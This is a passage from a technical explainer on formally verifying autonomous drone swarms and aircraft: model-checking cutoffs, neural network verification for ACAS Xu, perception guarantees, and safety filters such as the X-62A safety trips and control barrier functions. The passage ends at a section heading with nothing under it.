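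The authorisation example shows how a cutoff can work. Suppose there are ten identical drones, any of which may receive the authorisation or lose contact with the base, and some sequence of events ends with drones 3 and 7 both holding the authorisation. If we delete every event that involves the other eight drones, the remaining events are still possible, because drones 3 and 7 never depended on the others. The base's record now shows "nobody" wherever it had listed one of the eight. Two drones could therefore have produced the same violation by themselves, so checking two drones is enough for ten or a hundred.

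This reasoning fails if the drones depend on one another. If drone 3 may attack only after two other drones have confirmed its target, then deleting the others also deletes the confirmations. The alpha algorithm is another example, because with alpha set to one, no cutoff for staying connected can be below four.

Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no general procedure can decide, for all systems, whether a property holds for groups of every size. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose each agent acts as one cell of a computer's memory, so that n agents together run the program with n cells, and the property to verify is "the program has not stopped". If the program does stop, it has used a finite amount of memory, so some group is large enough to violate the property.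 The property therefore holds for every group size only if the program never stops, and a procedure that could always verify groups of any size would solve the halting problem.

Engineers can still verify a particular swarm, but they have to restrict its design. In the halting argument, each agent stands for a particular memory cell with particular neighbours. Identical agents with a finite number of states and limited ways of communicating may be unable to form such a computer. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems*, identify three classes of system, distinguished by how agents interact with one another and their environment, and provide procedures for finding cutoffs in each. A design team that wants a proof for any number of drones would benefit from choosing its communication rules with these classes in mind.

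Another technique counts the drones in each mode instead of tracking them individually. Ten drones with five modes have 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million, but only 1,001 sets of counts. Replacing exact counts with "none", "one" and "several" leaves at most 243, whatever the size of the group. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) uses a method of this kind to check swarms of any size on a smaller model, and tests it on the alpha algorithm. This simplification can produce false alarms because a model that records only "several" may allow moves that no real group could make.

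Later work has relaxed some of the restrictions. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) allows variables with infinitely many possible values. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the approach to agents that combine neural networks with written rules.

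Some constraints cannot hold for every group size. If drones fly at the same height and stay at least 50 metres apart, only about 500 fit in one square kilometre. Separation can therefore be proved for any number of drones only if the search area grows with the group or some drones are allowed to leave it.

### Probabilities and opponents

Sometimes a commander needs to know how often a failure will happen. Probabilistic model checking calculates this by attaching a probability to each move in the model. The probability of failure from any state is the average of the failure probabilities of the states that can follow it, weighted by how likely each one is to come next. The checker writes one such equation for each state and solves them together.

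In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues used the probabilistic model checker PRISM on their unmanned aircraft. With a perfect sensor, the aircraft always turned right when another approached head-on. With a sensor that detected an approaching aircraft 95 per cent of the time, the probability that it obeyed this rule throughout a flight fell to 0.867. This is lower than 0.95, probably because a flight can include several encounters. The chance of detecting two aircraft out of two is 0.95², or about 0.90, and the chance for three out of three is about 0.86.

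Figures like this help engineers compare designs, and regulators set limits in similar terms. For instance, a single fault that could cause a catastrophe must not occur more than once in a billion flying hours. But the figures are only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If the sensor detects 95 per cent of aircraft in clear weather and 80 per cent in fog, a figure based on clear weather will be far too optimistic in fog.

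An opponent can change his behaviour in response to the drones. A stochastic game models this by combining chance with the choices of two or more players. The model checker searches for the strategy that gives one side the best result it can guarantee, whatever the other side does.

For example, suppose the base can send an abort order three times within the ten-second limit, and each transmission has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. Without a jammer, all three fail with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Now suppose the base has two channels and a jammer can block one of them during each transmission. If the base always uses the same channel, the jammer blocks every order. The base's best strategy is to choose a channel at random each time, which gives each transmission a 45 per cent chance of arriving. All three then fail with probability 0.55³, or about 17 per cent.

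A model that treated jamming as random interference would not show the difference between these two strategies. The 17 per cent figure applies only to this jammer, because one that can block both channels at once will stop every order.

### Continuous motion and real robots

Real drones move along continuous paths, not from cell to cell. A checking tool can handle such motion by calculating a region that contains every position the drones could reach. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed Autonomous Systems (Benchmark Proposal)*, published 12 test problems in which groups of two to ten ground robots move in formation. For two robots, the researchers let each start anywhere within a small box and showed that the distance between their centres always stayed above the required minimum. They did not analyse the larger groups.

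Another approach is to build a plan that satisfies the specification from the start. Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm-STL*, write specifications for a group without assigning tasks to particular members. An order that at least three drones stay over a river crossing from the fifth minute to the tenth would look like this:

G₍₅,₁₀₎ (number of drones over the crossing ≥ 3)

Here G means "at every moment in this period". The method encloses each group in an imaginary ellipsoid and plans a route for the ellipsoid. If the whole ellipsoid avoids an obstacle, so does every agent inside it. The planning problem does not grow with the number of agents, and in tests this method was faster than planning for each agent separately for groups of six or more. The guarantee also requires the agents to stay inside the ellipsoid and keep apart within it, and it assumes that each agent's acceleration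 follows its commands exactly, which a strong gust could prevent.

Abeywickrama and colleagues compared a model with real machines. They studied five robots that collect items in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square, with a forbidden zone in front of the fire exit. The robots wandered at random and avoided obstacles, but nothing in their programs kept them out of the zone. The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations and ten detailed ones, each lasting 200 seconds, and used the results to build models for the model checker PRISM. In the model based on the simple simulations, PRISM found a robot in the forbidden zone after about 11 seconds.

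They then ran five trials with physical robots and tracked them with cameras. The robots entered the zone in reality too, but for much longer than in the detailed simulation:

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the surrounding buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the buffer zone | 31 s | 80 s |

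The model was enough to show that the design was unsafe, but it would have been a poor guide to the size of the risk. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the robots moved at random and there were few trials. The cameras also lost sight of robots at times, once for almost 23 seconds.

Building a model from simulations has another weakness. The checker searches every path in the model, but the model contains only what the simulated robots happened to do, averaged over many runs. A violation in such a model is a useful warning, though if the checker had found none, that would not have proved the robots' programs free of violations.

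### The five constraints

For the ten drones, model checking can establish something about every constraint, though often less than the commander wants:

| Constraint | What model checking can establish | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Protected zone | The drones' rules never choose a route through the zone | Bounds on position error and on drift from the planned route |
| Separation | The avoidance rules never bring two drones too close in the model | The drones detect one another and turn as the model predicts |
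| Authorisation | Only one drone at a time holds a current authorisation, whatever the size of the group | A bound on clock error, and no way to release a weapon without the authorisation |
| Abort | A drone that receives the order breaks off within ten seconds | The order arrives in time |
| Civilian objects | No drone attacks an object that its software has labelled civilian | The label is correct |

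The authorisation constraint suits model checking best because it concerns software records and messages. It can also help with the abort constraint. If each authorisation expires after eight seconds unless the base renews it, the base can abort an attack by not renewing. The drone then has to break off within eight seconds plus the clock error, even if a jammer blocks every message. However, the jammer can also stop every authorised attack by blocking the renewals.

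When checking a safety property, the model can allow more than the real machine can do. If the model lets a radio link fail at any moment, the proof also covers a radio that fails only in heavy rain. The extra freedom may cause false alarms, but it cannot cause the check to miss a violation. A check can miss violations if the model allows less than the machine can do, for example if the link never fails in the model.

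Engineers can often deal with a known difference by adding a margin. Suppose the drones' position error is at most five metres, and they fly at 20 metres per second and check their position every half second. A drone can travel ten metres between checks, so the model should forbid every grid cell that comes within 15 metres of the hospital's zone. If false satellite signals could shift the drones by 300 metres, the margin would have to be 310 metres, which might cover most of the search area.

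The software on the drone can also differ from the model. Webster and colleagues assume conventional checks have shown that the two match. They partly avoid the problem with their Gwendolen agent, because the checker examines the agent's program itself. After each flight, engineers can compare the drone's log with the model. If the clock was five seconds slow and the model allows only two, the proof does not cover that drone.

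## ACAS Xu: proofs about neural networks that steer aircraft

Engineers can prove some properties of a neural network by treating it as a long formula, even though it has no written rules for a model checker to explore. They have done this mostly with early prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's task resembles the separation constraint, although each network considers only one other aircraft, called the intruder.

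The developers of ACAS Xu first stored the best manoeuvre for each situation in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needed more than two gigabytes of memory, which caused concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory to spare. Neural networks that imitate the table need less than three megabytes.

The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the system's own previous advisory. The developers trained 45 separate networks, one for each combination of nine values of that time and five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the remaining five inputs, passes them through 300 units in six layers and produces a score for each of the five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the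 left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

### Two cases for every unit

Each unit in these networks calculates a weighted sum, z, of the numbers from the previous layer. It then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

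A unit is therefore either active, with an output equal to z, or inactive, with an output of zero. Once a verifier fixes the case for every unit, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard software can quickly check whether any input breaks the property. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds on each unit's sum. If the bounds show that the sum is positive for every input the property covers, the verifier can ignore the inactive case. If the bounds don't settle a unit, the verifier branches, treating the two cases as separate problems. Each problem covers fewer inputs, so the bounds on other units become tighter and often settle them too.

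A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a drone's network has one input, x, the distance to its nearest neighbour in hundreds of metres:

A = max(0, 2 − x)

B = max(0, 1 − x)

score = 2A − B

The drone turns away if the score is above 0.5. We want to prove that it turns whenever its neighbour is within 150 metres, so x runs from 0 to 1.5.

Over this range 2 − x lies between 0.5 and 2, so A is always active. That reduces the four combinations to two. The sum inside B lies between −0.5 and 1, so B could be in either case, and its output is between 0 and 1. The score is then at least 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, which is too low to prove the property. This bound is pessimistic because it combines A's smallest value, which occurs at x = 1.5, with B's largest, which occurs at x = 0. So we branch on B:

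- If B is active, x is at most 1 and the score is 2(2 − x) − (1 − x) = 3 − x, which is at least 2.
- If B is inactive, x is at least 1 and the score is 2(2 − x) = 4 − 2x, which is at least 1.

The score is above 0.5 in both cases, so the drone turns at every distance up to 150 metres, including those nobody tested. If the property had covered distances up to 190 metres, the inactive case would have given a score of 0.2 at x = 1.9, and the verifier would have returned that distance as a counterexample.

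A better bound can make the branching unnecessary. Over this range, B is never above the straight line 1 − 2x/3. The score is therefore at least 2(2 − x) − (1 − 2x/3) = 3 − 4x/3, which is never below 1. The leading verifiers now pass straight-line bounds like this through every layer of a network and branch only where the bounds are too loose.

### Reluplex in 2017

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, adapts a standard algorithm for linear problems. It searches for an input that breaks the property, and lets units temporarily violate the ReLU formula while it adjusts their values. It branches on a unit only after repeated adjustments fail. The researchers often found that after Reluplex had branched on about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds settled the rest.

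They tested ten properties, five of which give an idea of the range:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
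| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Unfinished for the one network tested | Not given |
| If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample | 11 hours |

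The counterexample was an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's, and the researchers expected retraining to correct it. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow, failed on 35 networks. The researchers accepted this because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. When a verifier finds such a disagreement, a person has to decide whether the network or the specification is wrong.

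Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving the hardest puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof builds one of these puzzles, called 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to set a number of switches to 0 or 1 so that they satisfy every clause in a list. A typical clause requires at least one of three particular switches, q₁, q₂ and q₃, to be 1, and a single ReLU unit can test it:

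clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This gives 0 if all three switches are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that worked quickly on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

This limit is milder than the one on swarms of any size, for which no general procedure exists. A procedure for checking a single network always finishes in principle, though it may take impractically long. The limit also concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

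### What verifiers handle now

Developers of these programs compete each year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams, and eleven entered the following year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The organisers allowed 116 seconds for each problem, or six hours in total. Reluplex had spent about ten days on a slightly smaller set and left five problems unfinished. Some of the gain comes from faster hardware, since the winning programs use graphics processors. The problems are now routine enough that MathWorks uses them as a worked example for its engineering software, in *Verify VNN-COMP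 Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

Networks that process images are still difficult to verify. On 200 problems about photographs, with networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million adjustable numbers, the best program solved 80 per cent. The program's developers had proposed these problems and left out photographs that a basic version of their method could already verify. On 60 problems chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, the same program solved 38. Each of these small photographs consists of 3,072 numbers, compared with the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network.

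The verifiers also make mistakes. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample, while the fourth-place program had 94. Some errors are ordinary bugs. Others can arise because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds every calculation. If an input lies very close to the boundary between two advisories, a proof about the exact network may not hold for the network on the aircraft. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program could check.

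### Correct advice and unsafe flights

Each property in the table concerns a single piece of advice. One, for example, is that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network that alternated every second between "strong left" and "strong right" would satisfy this property, but the turns would cancel out and the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder. A proof that the aircraft stay apart therefore has to cover the closed loop, which is the controller together with the vehicle and surroundings that its outputs change.

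Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to produce such a proof under very favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A flight is unsafe if the two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally with no vertical separation. Real flights are harder, so there is little reason to think a system that fails under these assumptions would be safe in practice.

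Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the networks. This leaves a limited number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on them instead of reasoning about every unit. It then works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups, of which there were about 1.27 million at the first level of rounding.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
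3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those positions, and discard every position where their advice would not have led to the collision.
4. Repeat the last two steps. If no positions remain, this group of collisions cannot happen. If the aircraft reach the distance at which the system first becomes active, about 18.5 kilometres, the program has found a complete route to a collision.

The program usually found such a route in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the routes on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but did not escape. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of an intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a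 few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers, and Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause.

Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 collisions, about one in 88,000. When the height difference was changing, most batches of 1.5 million produced none. In 150 million simulations of this kind, no collision occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

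The collisions do not show that ACAS Xu makes flying more dangerous. The networks were early prototypes, and many of the collisions involve a very slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. A system can prevent far more collisions than it causes, and the developers of ACAS Xu measured this by comparing simulated encounters with and without it. But an average can hide cases like the intruder from behind, where the aircraft would have been safe if the system had done nothing.

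Bak and Tran did prove that, in a narrower range of conditions, the rounded version allows no collisions when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, whose advice between the rounded values may differ. An engineer could close this gap by building the rounding into the aircraft, though this usually makes the advice slightly worse. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second could pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

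Network verifiers can also check a closed loop if engineers include the vehicle's motion in the network. In the 2026 competition, two programs solved all 80 problems about whether a neural controller keeps a simplified four-rotor drone stable. A small neural network trained to imitate the physics represented the drone's motion, so the proof doesn't cover any error in that imitation.

### Several aircraft

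If the intruder also carries ACAS Xu, it will turn too, so an analysis that assumes it flies straight no longer applies. In a larger group, a drone might have a neighbour on each side, and its networks might advise "strong right" to avoid one and "strong left" to avoid the other. The designers then need a rule for combining the advice, and no proof about two aircraft covers that rule.

A verifier can represent a group by joining copies of the agents' networks, one for each agent at each time step. Ten drones, each with a 300-unit network, followed for one minute in one-second steps, need 10 × 60 × 300 = 180,000 units. That is 600 times as many as in one ACAS Xu network, and the worst-case number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of units.

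Such a check will finish if the number of steps is fixed, but there is no general procedure for an unlimited number of steps, even for a single agent. An idealised network that calculates with exact numbers can store a computer's whole memory in the digits of one number and update it at every step. A procedure that could always decide whether the agent ever reaches a forbidden state would therefore solve the halting problem, as with swarms of any size. Real computers store only a limited number of digits, so the difficulty there is the enormous number of states. Bak and Tran's rounding is one way to reduce that number.

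Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed methods to verify neural agents in environments that can change unpredictably, and to verify what groups of such agents can achieve strategically. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends this work to agents with memory and specifies their behaviour in temporal logic. Cutoffs also exist for some groups of partly neural agents.

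Opponents make the problem harder still. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models two agents with opposite aims. Each agent uses a neural network to turn exact positions into one of a limited number of observations, then chooses its actions by conventional methods. In the paper's example, two vehicles compete for parking spaces on a square, and the network assigns every point to one of 16 cells. This divides infinitely many positions into a finite number of regions, so a computer can approximate how well each side can do against the other's best play.

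The method extends to larger groups if the agents form two opposing coalitions. But each vehicle has five actions, so adding a vehicle to a coalition multiplies the coalition's joint actions by up to five. The method also assumes that every agent knows the full state of the game, which opposing forces never do. Yan and colleagues point out that no general algorithms exist for games with hidden information. Their calculation also gives less weight to later events, so a good result does not prove that a violation never happens.

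Agents may also have goals that are different but not opposite, as when two allied groups each want to finish their own search first. The usual solution is an equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own plan alone. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), by Yan, Santos and colleagues, shows that the standard exact method, which works backwards from the last step, can produce arbitrarily bad equilibria, and proposes an approximate method instead. The published examples are small. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) presents strategies for a collision-avoidance example over two short horizons, with starting times of three and four, whereas one of Bak and Tran's collisions took 159 seconds to develop.

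### From distances to pixels

All the ACAS Xu properties depend on the inputs having a clear meaning. An engineer can write "the intruder is near" as "the distance is less than 1,500 metres" because distance is one of the inputs. A drone that has to spare civilian objects instead takes a camera image as its input. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and nobody can write a formula for which combinations show an ambulance. A program that could decide this for every image would already be a perfect classifier, which is what the engineers were trying to build.

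Verifiers usually prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take one image and show that no small change to its pixels alters the label. This protects against some interference but does not show that the label is right. If the network labels an ambulance as a tank, the proof guarantees that it will give every slightly altered version of the picture the same wrong label.

The permitted changes are also very small. In one set of 100 competition problems, a camera in a room moves by a distance on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best programs solved 99 of them. Larger changes are harder to cover. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and labels 84 per cent of them correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, a verifier could prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by two brightness levels out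 of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of eight levels, labelled only 57 per cent correctly, and the proofs covered 35 per cent.

Engineers can sometimes restore meaningful inputs with an image generator, a second network that produces the picture a camera would take from a given position. One set of 60 competition problems concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. With the generator attached, the inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine programs solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover every picture the generator produces from the permitted inputs, but they do not apply to a snowy taxiway if the generator never produces pictures of snow.

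Another approach is a perception contract, which states how accurate the camera software must be and under what conditions. For example, a contract might require that in daylight, the software's estimate of the distance to any drone within 500 metres be wrong by at most ten metres. If the contract holds, engineers can prove the 50-metre separation constraint without analysing images, by making each drone keep an estimated distance of 60 metres. Nobody has proved the contract itself, but testers can put accurate position receivers on two drones, compare the true distance with the estimate, and search for conditions in which the error exceeds ten metres.

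A contract for civilian objects would have to cover the labels the software gives them. Labelling errors have no natural size, and a single one may kill people. Statistical guarantees can bound how often these errors occur. If the software correctly labels all of 3,000 randomly chosen civilian objects, its true error rate is below about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it then meets 200 such objects in an operation, the chance of at least one error could still be as high as 18 per cent.

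Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to measure a classifier's uncertainty and lets the software give several labels when it is unsure. The set of labels contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99.9 per cent, and a drone could hold fire whenever the set includes a civilian label. In the method's basic form, however, the guarantee is an average over all objects. If one object in 2,000 is an ambulance, the software could be wrong about every ambulance and still meet the 99.9 per cent target. Engineers can set a separate target for ambulances if they have enough pictures of them. Both methods also assume that the objects in the operation resemble those in the labelled examples, and an enemy can break that assumption by painting trucks to look like ambulances.

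More data cannot solve the problem when an object's legal status depends on something the picture doesn't show. A photograph of a school with children inside can be identical to one taken after soldiers have moved in. Software that receives only the photograph will give both the same label, and one of those labels will be wrong.

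## The X-62A and aircraft formations: a safety filter around an unverified pilot

Engineers who cannot prove that a neural network will fly an aircraft safely can place a simpler controller, called a safety filter, between the network and the aircraft. The filter passes on the network's commands while the aircraft is well within its limits and overrides them when the aircraft is about to break one. The engineers then have to verify only the filter, by proving that from every situation it permits, some manoeuvre still keeps the aircraft within its limits, and that the filter begins this manoeuvre in time. They can replace the network without repeating the proof.

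### A filter for human pilots

US fighters have carried a filter of this kind since 2014, though it overrides a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. Pilots can faint in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which the pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground.

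The U.S. Air Force requires the system to act only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a filter that intervened on every low pass would get in their way. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) explains that the system therefore starts its recovery at the last instant.

Before the Air Force adopted Auto GCAS, testers flew it for 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company helped develop the system, and a count of saves omits any crashes it failed to prevent. The record is still good evidence that a filter can work in service, although mountains are easy obstacles because their positions are mapped and they do not move or react to the aircraft.

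### Learned agents in a fighter

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight controls. In December 2022, agents trained by machine learning began flying it as part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The US Air Force's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 such flights in the first 16 days of that month.

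By September 2023 the agents were flying mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were just over a second apart. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent at any time, but did not during the dogfights.

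Besides the pilots, the aircraft has an automatic system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Engineers first showed in the late 1990s that the system worked, and the Test Pilot School left it unchanged for the learned agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said this kept the risk of every test flight no higher than that of normal F-16 flying.

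The arrangement also let the engineers work quickly. Kohler reports that they made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. If safety had depended on a proof about the agents, each change could have invalidated that proof. AFRL says that with the safety trips in place, the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours.

The safety trips protect the aircraft, but a combat pilot also has to follow rules about other people. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Pentagon update that lists combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. According to the update, the team trained the agents to comply with these rules and tested whether they did, "in advance of formal verification methods". The evidence that the agents follow these rules is therefore weaker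 than a proof that the system will block every violation.

Training can also leave out rules that human pilots take for granted. The agents' early simulations did not include the aircraft's structural limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, and engineers added them before the live flights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, reports that pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The engineers added a rule about closing speed to its training, and the company says safety and precision improved immediately. Training with such a rule makes a dangerous approach less likely, whereas a filter with the same rule would block the approach.

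### Wingmen without a cockpit

A safety pilot is a poor backup in combat because people react too slowly. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued in 2023 that even the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover about 160 metres in three tenths of a second. The aircraft the Air Force now wants will also have no pilot on board.

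These collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025. Anduril began flight tests of its competing YFQ-44A that October and emphasised that the aircraft was piloted semi-autonomously (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). In a later test, a human operator sent mission-level commands to a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while software from Collins Aerospace flew it (Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*).

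Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* describes a flight in which the YFQ-44A switched in the air from one company's autonomy software to another's, after the first had completed its test. A proof about either program would not cover the other, but the same safety filter could run beneath both. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the Air Force tested this kind of protection on the X-62A in April 2026, when it installed a third-party agent and tried out improved safety rules that keep an aircraft within limits set by its users.

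Other tests have brought the agents closer to real operations. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts of a live aircraft in eight flights, using its own infrared sensor. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. DARPA (2026) announced in July that a learned agent had flown an F-16 converted from a standard fleet aircraft, with a pilot aboard who could switch between human and AI control.

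The uncrewed jets have also begun to fly with crewed fighters. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reported on such flights in September. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight, according to Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* says the pilot gave broad instructions and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres. Only one drone took part. The Air Force wants 500 of these aircraft ready for combat by 2032, and DARPA plans tests with several AI-flown aircraft at once, where each aircraft will be a moving obstacle to the others.

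### A margin that cannot run out

Many filters for moving vehicles use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that calculates a safety margin from the vehicles' state x, such as their positions and speeds. The margin is positive when the vehicles have room to spare, and it must never fall below zero.

Suppose two drones fly head-on at 15 metres per second each, so that the distance between them shrinks by 30 metres every second. They must stay 50 metres apart, and each can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The margin is the distance left over after they have braked:

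h = d − 50 − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance between the drones, v is their closing speed and b is their combined braking. If both brake, b is 10 and they need 30²/20 = 45 metres to stop closing. At a distance of 120 metres, the margin is 120 − 50 − 45 = 25 metres.

*Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation* gives the usual condition that a filter enforces. In general form, the filter permits a command only if:

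dh/dt + a(h) ≥ 0

The term dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes. The function a is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. Drones may therefore use up a large margin quickly, but must use it up more slowly as it shrinks. When the margin reaches zero, dh/dt can't be negative, so the margin can't fall below zero.

For example, let a(h) be half the margin. If the drones hold their speed, the margin falls by 30 metres per second, which the filter allows only while the margin is at least 60 metres, so it first intervenes at a distance of 155 metres. At 120 metres the margin may fall by only 12.5 metres per second, and each drone has to brake at about 2.9 metres per second squared. The required braking approaches its maximum as the margin approaches zero. Full braking by both drones always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has a permitted command.

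But if only one drone brakes, b falls to 5:

| What the drones do from 120 metres | Distance needed to end the approach | Margin | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both brake | 45 m | 25 m | 75 m |
| One brakes and the other holds its speed | 90 m | −20 m | 30 m |

The separation constraint still fails even though the braking drone does everything its filter requires. Even the 30-metre figure assumes that the drone can stop and then fly backwards, which an aeroplane cannot do. The guarantee depends on how the other agent behaves, just as the second drone boat in a line depends on the first not stopping without warning.

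A cautious designer could assume that the other drone will never brake. The filter must then keep drones approaching at this speed at least 140 metres apart instead of 95, which leaves less room for the search. Even 140 metres may be too little against a hostile drone, because it could accelerate as hard as its target brakes and keep the closing speed at 30 metres per second until one of them reaches its top speed.

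The margin also depends on the position data. If the data are half a second old, the drones are 15 metres closer than the filter calculates. If each drone's position is also wrong by five metres in the worst direction, they are another ten metres closer, which uses up the whole 25-metre margin. A false satellite signal makes the calculated distance wrong if it shifts the reported position of only one drone, but not if it shifts both equally.

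### A barrier filter on the X-62A

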